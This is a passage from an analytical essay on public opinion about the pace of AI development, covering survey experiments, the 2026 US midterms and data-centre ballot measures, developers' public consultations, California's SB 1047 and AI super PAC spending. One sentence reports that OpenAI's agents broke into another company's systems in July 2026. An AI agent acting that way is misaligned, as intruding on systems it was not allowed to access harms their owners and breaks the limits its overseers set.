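The warning therefore added about 3 points, and the opposing statement took away about 1. With some 330 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is at least 7 points, so the warning could have had a modest effect, but it clearly didn't create the majority. The follow-up also makes the wording a less likely explanation for the drop from 69% to 58%, because a question with the same kind of warning got only 61%. Differences between the two samples may matter more. However, many people in the group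 with no argument had probably heard about the leaders' letter in the news, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

#### The race with China

Executives and lobbyists have repeatedly argued that strict rules would give China the advantage, TIME notes. The closest randomised test was in the 2019 survey and concerned military AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that everyone read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read an article arguing that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and a control group read no article.

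The argument for staying ahead had no detectable effect on whether people wanted more investment in military AI or more cooperation with China. GovAI reports that the Musk article reduced agreement with investing by 27%, which is presumably the change in average agreement, not the share of people who changed their minds. The Hawking article warned of the same danger but had no clear effect, so it is hard to say why the two articles' results differed.

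People also didn't treat investing and cooperating as alternatives, even though both questions spelled out a drawback. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05. That may explain why Americans can say they want both to win the race and to be careful. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* reports that people who rated American dominance as very important still preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to oversee advanced AI.

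When pollsters make people choose between caution and speed, more tend to choose caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The poll had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much mentioning China reduced support for stricter rules. We know of no randomised test of how the China argument affects support for a pause, which is surprising given how often people use it.

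#### Delayed medical benefits

Delayed medical advances could be the strongest argument against slowing down. In Pew's comparison of the public with experts, Americans were most hopeful about medical care. Again, no randomised test of this argument's effect on support for a pause has been found. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) offers a hint, since respondents did not believe many of the "miraculous claims" about health in a techno-optimistic script. But people who reject a promise of miracles can still be swayed by a specific delay, such as a cancer drug arriving three years late.

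#### Lost jobs and the environment

Arguments about jobs seem to increase support for regulation, at least among some people. Bullock and colleagues report an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This is weak evidence against the idea that only ignorance makes people cautious.

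A favourable message about AI can also reduce support for regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American respondents positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those people became more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. The environment is far from most people's main worry about AI, so a message about a bigger worry might have a larger effect. However, a fall in average support doesn't necessarily reverse a majority, and none of the arguments tested in the experiments described here has been shown to do that.

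### Standards, pauses and bans

The preference for safety persisted when people had to choose, when the order changed, and when careless respondents were left out, although it was weak in India and China. Support for safety standards is therefore likely to be genuine, but this isn't proof, because the conjoint tested an aim, "strengthening people's safety", without including the drawbacks of a standard such as testing before release. The best direct evidence is still the AI Policy Institute's series of paired choices, in which safety standards were more popular than both a ban and no regulation.

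Support for a pause or a ban is less firm, but apparently not because people are easily persuaded to drop it. Support for the six-month pause stayed close to 60% after a warning and a counterargument. Support for the institute's ban changed much more when mandatory standards were also an option. This fits a settled wish for protection better than a lack of real opinions on the issue.

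## How people use AI and how they vote on it

Some people doubt the polls because so many people use AI products. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Using an AI product takes time and sometimes money, while telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes almost no effort. Economists call a preference that shows in people's behaviour a *revealed preference*, and often trust it more than a survey answer. The sceptics argue that people who keep taking up new AI products can't be very worried about how quickly companies develop the next ones.

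Use on this scale would be hard to explain if most users found AI worthless or wanted today's products withdrawn, and CBS News found that very few Americans want a complete stop. But someone who opens a chatbot is only choosing a product, while pollsters ask about the speed of the whole industry, which no single user controls.

### Why a user might want slower development

Suppose a translator can use an AI tool for her work. We can score her position without any AI as zero and use invented numbers for the rest. If companies develop AI slowly, the tool is worth 2 points to her. If they develop it fast, she gets a better tool worth 3 points, but fast development also does her 5 points of harm through lower fees, more fraud and some risk of disaster, whether or not she uses the tool.

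| Pace of development | She uses the tool | She doesn't use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 3 − 5 = −2 | −5 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 |

She does better using the tool whether development is fast or slow. She would still much prefer slow development, which leaves her at 2 instead of −2. But giving up the tool won't slow development, because losing one customer in a billion doesn't change a company's plans. If she quits while development is fast, she drops from −2 to −5.

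A colleague of hers might expect fast development to do only half a point of harm. He would end up at 2.5 if development is fast and 2 if it is slow, so he would want it fast. Both translators use the tool every day, so they count equally in OpenAI's user total even though they disagree about speed.

The example shows that using AI is compatible with wanting slower development, but not how many users want that. It also leaves out that users together pay for development, so a mass boycott could slow it. Each person who joined, however, would lose a useful tool and have almost no effect on the pace, so someone in the translator's position might prefer a law that binds every company.

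Survey data fit this account better than they fit the argument from use. In Gallup's survey, most Americans who used AI every day were worried about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

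In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults from a probability panel whether AI was good or bad for them and, separately, for society. Half said it was good for them and 49% said it was bad for them, while 42% called it good for society and 57% called it bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. At least 8% therefore think AI is good for them but not for society. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a wider gap in a Fox News poll of voters a year earlier, in which 50% called AI good in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society.

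Many people have tried AI, yet 49% say it is bad for them. Some may have tried it once and given up. Others may be like the translator, who gains from using the tool but would be better off if the technology had never arrived. Expectations were also modest, with only 20% seeing a big chance that AI would make people more productive and 38% seeing little or no chance.

These questions weren't about speed, but the ABC poll also asked about regulation. About two-thirds of respondents said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI's growth and development. Since half of Americans think AI is good for them, at least one in six must think so and also want more regulation.

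The poll also adds to the conflicting evidence on age. Among people under 30, 65% said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. It is a third random sample in which young people were more negative.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

People who can't slow AI down through their choices as customers can try to do so by voting. The Democrats did well in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when Americans elected a new Congress and many state officials.

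AI ranked fairly low among voters' concerns. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published less than a month before the election, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, about level with gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%) and far behind the economy (84%). AI ranked 9th among supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) and 12th among supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

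Exit polls seem to show more concern. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same question as being about "AI and data centers". If that is right, the 56% includes people who were angry about a local building project and had no view on how fast AI should develop.

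The 56% is also low for a question that lets voters call as many issues "major" as they like. CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. It also found that over half called data centres a major factor, though this may not independently confirm NBC's result because news organisations share exit-poll data.

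The research firm SSRS surveyed more than 79,000 voters for a group of news organisations and asked them to name the single most important issue. Estado de Minas' *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026) reports that 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration. The remaining 15% includes everyone who chose health care, foreign policy or crime, so even if AI was on the list, at most a small minority can have chosen it.

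A low-ranking issue can still decide a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by 50% to 45.1% after running an advertisement that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If data centres made one voter in 40 switch from Husted to Brown, they account for the whole margin. But other factors could also have moved that many voters. President Trump, who had endorsed Husted, had an approval rating of 38% in CBS's early exit polls, and three-quarters of voters thought the economy was in poor shape.

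The Texas governor's race is even harder to interpret, because voters who disliked data centres could have had reason to support either candidate. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a moratorium and dismissed his pause as "in name only".

In *Talking Points Memo's Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms (2026)*, survey researchers describe their August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour the Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue may have changed votes more widely, but some voters may have turned against data centres because the Democrats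 did, or because Trump was promoting them.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Party loyalty or other issues mattered more to most of these voters.

### The votes on data centres

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without having to choose a party. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. For the whole year, the election website Ballotpedia counted 47 decided measures, 46 of which went in favour of limits (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). Other trackers'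 totals differ slightly, but they also list only one win for the industry.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts communities instead of measures, and one community, Wilmington, voted on four separate zoning changes. The table gives some results from WOWO, Free Press Journal, Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

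| Place | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban data centres within city limits? | Nearly 77% in favour |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centres within city limits? | Two to one in favour |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone four sites to allow data centres? | About 80% against each change |
| Joliet, Illinois | Restrict data centres? | Nearly 80% in favour |
| Kansas (one local measure) | Ban centres using over 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years? | Passed |
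| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review of industrial projects, including data centres? | Rejected |

No state voted to ban data centres, so The New Republic's headline overstates the outcome. Talking Points Memo also wrongly lists an "outright ban" in Ohio, where the campaign group Conserve Ohio is still trying to get a statewide limit on the 2027 ballot. Many of the local measures are milder than a ban. Some last only 180 days, and the most common kind caps a centre's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. For comparison, a company proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant in Upper Sandusky to supply a single data centre next door.

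The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people are most likely to organise one where a developer wants to build. Ohio Northern University's statewide poll found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed a data centre in their community and 57% supported legal restrictions. Both majorities were much smaller than those in Upper Sandusky or Wilmington.

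#### What the votes were about

Most opponents of data centres seem to have had local reasons. In the survey reported in Talking Points Memo, people explained their opposition in their own words. Of all respondents, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. Quinnipiac's respondents gave electricity costs, water use and noise as their main reasons. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she doesn't oppose AI in general.

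Electricity prices had already influenced votes a year earlier. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities, after six increases in two years had raised a typical household's bill to $175 a month (Associated Press, *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025). A voter could have supported that change while wanting AI to develop as fast as possible, if they simply didn't want to pay for the electricity it uses.

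The measures would also do little for safety directly. National Law Review lists the issues behind them as power demand, size, community input, local incentives and the pace of approvals. A power cap applies equally to a data centre that trains a dangerous model and one that streams films. A company that loses one site can train the same model at another, and analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development, but that would be a side effect of what most of these voters said they wanted.

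Still, dislike of AI probably played some part. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose having a data centre nearby, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. The ABC poll also suggests this, since 66% opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, not far below the 72% who opposed one in their own community. Local nuisances such as noise can't fully explain that national opposition, but higher electricity prices and environmental damage could, because people may worry about those nationally.

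### Whether caution moves votes

Opposition to data centres is clearly strong enough to affect how people vote when they can vote on the issue directly, and it can also lead them to remove local politicians. On the day Piqua banned data centres, its voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a project for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Pew asked registered voters nationally about leaders who support data centres nearby, and found that 43% dislike them "a lot", while 3% like them a lot.

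The evidence that people will vote for slower or safer AI is much weaker. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and only 2% extremely good, so a politician who defends the industry has few enthusiasts to rely on. But we can't infer from people's strong feelings about a technology what they would give up for a particular policy. None of the November measures covered safety testing or a pause in development, and the exit polls combined AI with data centres.

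This does not prove that voters are indifferent, because they rarely had a clear choice between parties on the pace of AI.

A better test would be a conjoint experiment that varies candidates' party and position on AI. It would show how many voters would cross party lines for a candidate who supports a pause, and how many for one who supports mandatory testing.

These elections were all American, and much less is known about voters elsewhere. Public First's survey of 15 countries found that many people are concerned about AI, but their concern may not affect how they vote. A voter in Spain or Nigeria who wants slower development can help elect a government that agrees, but that government has little direct control over how fast companies in California develop AI.

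## How developers have used and answered public opinion

Voters have little direct control over how fast AI companies work, so how the companies treat public opinion matters a lot. Critics accuse them of *selective discounting*, which means giving public opinion weight when it favours what they want to do and little weight when it doesn't, even when the evidence is equally good. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that wants more AI regulation, makes a related charge in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). He says some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is", while funding a group that opposes candidates who support regulation.

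To show that a company discounts evidence selectively, we would need two pieces of evidence of about equal quality, one favouring what the company wanted to do and the other favouring restraint. The company would have to act on the first and set aside the second, with no better explanation for the difference. Ignoring a poll is not enough, since the company may ignore every poll, and neither is opposing a popular bill, since it may simply think the bill is bad.

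Never asking people how fast a company should go is also different from asking them and discounting an unwelcome answer. People might reasonably object to either, but it is much easier to check whether a company asked.

### What developers asked the public

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organises public consultations on technology, asked the broadest question. In June 2023 it recruited 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, and asked what they most wanted to ensure as AI is made safe for the public. Participants compared suggested answers two at a time and could add their own. OpenAI agreed beforehand to join a roundtable with some of the participants and to respond to the results.

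The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) lists "People want regulation" as its first finding. A participant's call for sufficient regulation came second of 136 statements, with a score of 66, which roughly means that it won two-thirds of its comparisons. A statement in favour of scrapping regulations and letting AI run wild came last.

The demand for regulation was mostly missing from the discussion by the time OpenAI replied. The nonprofit had used that demand to support recommendations to companies, such as monitoring products after release and sharing data on how people use them. None of its six recommendations was for OpenAI to support a law. In its written response, OpenAI discussed overreliance on AI, AI literacy and its other consultations, and promised research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It didn't say which regulations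 it would accept.

The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, and gave the example of one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. They had set this criterion in advance, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked for it, but it kept the most restrictive opinion out of the vote.

#### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic worked with the same nonprofit in 2023 but asked a narrower question. It trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a summary for policymakers, acknowledges that a small number of developers set these principles with little chance for public input. About 1,000 Americans therefore received the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional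 AI public input process* (2023). They could vote on existing rules or propose new ones.

About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, than the model trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well in language and mathematics.

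Anthropic changed its actual product much less. The clearest case of the exercise changing something customers use came in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. The exercise concerned how a chatbot should answer, so Anthropic couldn't have learned from it whether people wanted the next chatbot released later, or at all.

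#### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) lists eight suggested questions, including how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and when it should give medical or legal advice. Teams could write their own questions, but the programme covered only the behaviour of models. OpenAI explained that it could test changes in behaviour directly by comparing a modified model with the original. It also said the results would not be binding, at least for now.

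In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the governance of the most powerful systems, and decisions about deploying them, "must have strong public oversight". None of the eight questions was about deployment. OpenAI described the grants as a first step and a complement to government regulation, so it didn't break a promise, but it consulted people about less important decisions than the ones it had said the public should oversee.

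OpenAI reviewed the experiments it had funded on public input in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Many teams found that participants' views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI concluded that it might need to ask the public more often, and set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

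That team's largest published exercise compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

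The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If it refers to pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the document.

The disagreements show more about how OpenAI treats public input. One of the changes it made clarified that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. It turned down two other requests:

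- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals.
- A large share wanted ChatGPT to be able to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was already inclined to allow it, but put it off until it had done more research and built safeguards.

In both cases, people wanted fewer restrictions and OpenAI refused, citing safety. This counts against the simplest version of the accusation, that a developer follows the public whenever the public is permissive.

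In October 2025, less than two months after deciding against erotica, OpenAI said it would allow it. When critics objected, Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) and compared the policy to the treatment of R-rated films. He appealed to adults' freedom, though he could have cited the survey. The survey probably made little difference, since OpenAI had favoured the change before it asked anyone.

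#### Meta's community forums

Meta has used a more demanding method, the deliberative poll, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups with experts available, and answer the survey again. At the October 2023 forum, 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered the principles that AI chatbots should follow, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

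Social Media Today reports that most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. Majorities also accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it. These results suited Meta, which sells such products, but Meta probably did not arrange them, because the organisers were independent.

In October 2024 another 887 people, from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives the guiding questions as how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. The first question presupposes that people want such experiences.

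Meta says it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", which is much vaguer than OpenAI's account of which changes it made and which it refused. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, presents publishing the results as a benefit in itself because other companies and governments can use them. That may be true, but publication doesn't show whether Meta ever changed a product because of a forum, or refused to.

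| Exercise | People taking part | Subject | Documented effect | Pace, release or regulation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Making AI safe for the public | Roundtable and written reply | Regulation, which participants raised |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | Experimental model; one principle in Claude 3 | No |
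| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | At least 500 required per team, ten teams | Model behaviour | New team; published code | Not among the suggested questions |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranking a model's answers | Some changes, including a clarification on political content; two requests turned down | No |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Principles for chatbots | Said to inform decisions | Not a guiding question |
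| Meta's forum, 2024 | 887 in five countries | AI agents | Said to inform decisions | Not a guiding question |

None of these exercises asked whether companies should build more powerful systems more slowly, or what they should have to prove before releasing one. The principles OpenAI lists as the basis for the prompts in the 2025 survey all concern how a finished model should respond. They include fairness, objectivity, empathy, erotica and political manipulation.

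### The fight over California's safety bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best early test of how developers respond when the public wants binding rules. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, proposed requiring safety plans from developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

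Both sides had polling in their favour. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times that summer and found 59% to 70% support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Most of the gap comes from the wording. In July, the institute told respondents that companies would have to test advanced AI for safety, and would be liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken "appropriate precautions", which few people would oppose. The Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that jobs might leave California.

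The institute's poll described the bill more accurately, because the $100 million threshold excluded nearly every small startup. Neither poll is a good estimate of what Californians would have thought after hearing a fair account of the bill. A developer could have dismissed both polls without being selective, but it would have been odd to dismiss the institute's and believe the Chamber's.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic asked for amendments, received some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some whose employers opposed it.

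These companies argued about the bill's effects and which level of government should act. OpenAI's later call for federal rules is consistent with what it said in 2024, although its position then might look like a way to avoid regulation, since Congress had passed no comparable law and seemed unlikely to.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

By the midterms, people in the industry were also trying to influence who would write the rules for AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Reuters, it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $50 million together with their firm, which has a stake in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave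 $25 million.

In an interview reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, Brockman cited research showing that Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. He praised the few politicians who support the technology "despite realizing it’s not the most popular thing". But OpenAI thanked him in both of its posts on democratic inputs, so he seems to have had some part in asking the public how AI should behave.

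Brockman's interview shows that he didn't consider public caution a reason to stop. This is the nearest thing to an open admission of selective discounting, but it isn't quite that, because he believes AI is important for the country, and someone can sincerely think the majority is wrong about a policy. He has also said that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation.

#### OpenAI's connection to the committee

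OpenAI says the donation was personal and that the company neither funds nor directs Leading the Future. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the committee. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, told Transformer in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of four funders, and later that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement.

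Leamer was in a position to know, but he may have said "OpenAI" when he meant its president. There is enough evidence to say that OpenAI's leaders helped the committee get started, but not to attribute the committee's campaigns to OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees appear to have had more influence on this than voters did. They pressed Lehane about the committee in May, and on 1 June the company published a statement distancing itself from it. In September, Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million. He wrote in an internal message, quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*, that the committee "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned against the committee, took this as proof that "the pressure is working". Political criticism may well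 have upset the staff, but the reason Brockman gave was the committee's effect inside the company.

#### What the money achieved

Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic and Amodei, among others, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. It is not the British polling firm of the same name. The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

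| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| In the primary contested by Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The 85% is weak evidence that voters agreed with Leading the Future, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept's own article, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), says the committees were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash.

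The industry did badly in the contested races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two other Republicans the network supported, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

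Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, says that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost. This probably describes the general-election races where the committees spent directly, since it can hardly be true of the whole election cycle. The New York Times, cited by Truthout, counted 30 Republicans whom the committees had backed before the election, but the two networks had at most 14 losing candidates between them, from both parties.

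Leading the Future's biggest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Its side spent less than his supporters did, so it would be hard to show that the group's money decided the result. But the campaign also upset OpenAI's staff and helped to mobilise people who want stricter rules.

Winning candidates didn't always adopt their backers' views. The political committee Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the committee's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But the committee doesn't need every winner to agree with it, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and a few friendly senators can block a law that most voters want.

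### Overriding state laws

Much of this spending was about whether a federal law should override state AI laws (pre-emption). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's committees as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. Andy Barr, whom Leading the Future supported for the Senate in Kentucky, wanted Congress to stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws.

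In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. But that June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI rules for ten years. Meta set up election committees that year to support state candidates who were friendly to AI.

The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll showed that most voters would accept pre-emption of state rules once there is a federal law. A company that wants one strict national standard is therefore close to the typical voter, but few voters support blocking state rules while Congress does nothing. The main question is how strict the federal law would be, and Leading the Future wanted a light one.

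### What developers said in 2026

In 2026 some developers moved towards the public's position. Employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. OpenAI called for binding federal regulation in early September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

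These developers cited risk as their reason. Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry. OpenAI said it would advocate international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", and quoted its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. Neither argued that companies should slow down because most people want them to.

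Blaettler suspects that executives have seen the polls and are saying what is popular without meaning it. If so, public opinion influences only what they say. Alternatively, developers may have become more worried for their own reasons, and the public happened to agree already.

The timing of OpenAI's call is consistent with both real concern about risk and a political motive for expressing it. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and AI was unpopular in an election year. Companies' next actions should be more informative. If OpenAI sincerely supports mandatory rules, it should support a specific bill that would delay some of its own releases.

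Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Like those who supported a slowdown, he focused on risk and how to manage it.

President Trump rejected both a slowdown and binding rules. After meeting AI executives in September, he said the industry should police itself because "they love our country", Truthout reports. He and six technology companies then signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Companies that want binding federal rules can therefore say, with some justification, that the government is blocking them. But parts of the industry had helped Trump. AI executives had given more than $220 million to his super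 PAC and other projects, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

### Innocent explanations

Developers often say that no company can slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on and take its customers. This explains why a company might keep going even if its leaders agreed with the public, but not why it would oppose rules that bind every company. If competition were the only obstacle, developers should welcome such rules, as Amodei and OpenAI now say they do. The argument is therefore a poor defence for anyone who funded Leading the Future, at least when it comes to American competitors. Rules are harder to impose on foreign competitors, which is why developers so often mention the race with China.

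Another explanation is that the speed of AI is a matter for governments, while companies decide how their chatbots behave. OpenAI can quickly rewrite the Model Spec, but it can't pass a law. This explains much of why the public input exercises were so narrow. However, companies also decide when to release a model and how much to test it first, as Meta's delay of Muse shows, and they could have asked the public about those decisions.

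Developers could also argue, with some justification, that polls are too blunt to guide policy, since support for a ban changes when standards are also an option. But their own efforts to gather public opinion have similar weaknesses. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey all had to read English, judged answers that the company had chosen in advance, and weren't asked to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety. AP-NORC's September poll had a random sample twice as large as OpenAI's. If OpenAI's survey was good enough to justify changing its rules, a poll with a better sample should carry some weight on how fast AI is developed.

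OpenAI reasonably says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input, and its 2025 clarification on political content was minor. Demanding better evidence for bigger decisions isn't biased, provided the company then collects that evidence. Meta already has a suitable method, the deliberative poll. Such a poll could give people the case for and against testing before release, including the drawbacks of delay, and then ask what they would require. No developer is known to have run one on this question.

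### A verdict for each company

#### OpenAI

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the test. Two of its public consultations had similar numbers of participants. In the 2023 consultation, Americans said they wanted sufficient regulation, but OpenAI's reply didn't address that. It then opposed California's bill. In the 2025 consultation, people said how they wanted political content handled, and OpenAI changed its rules.

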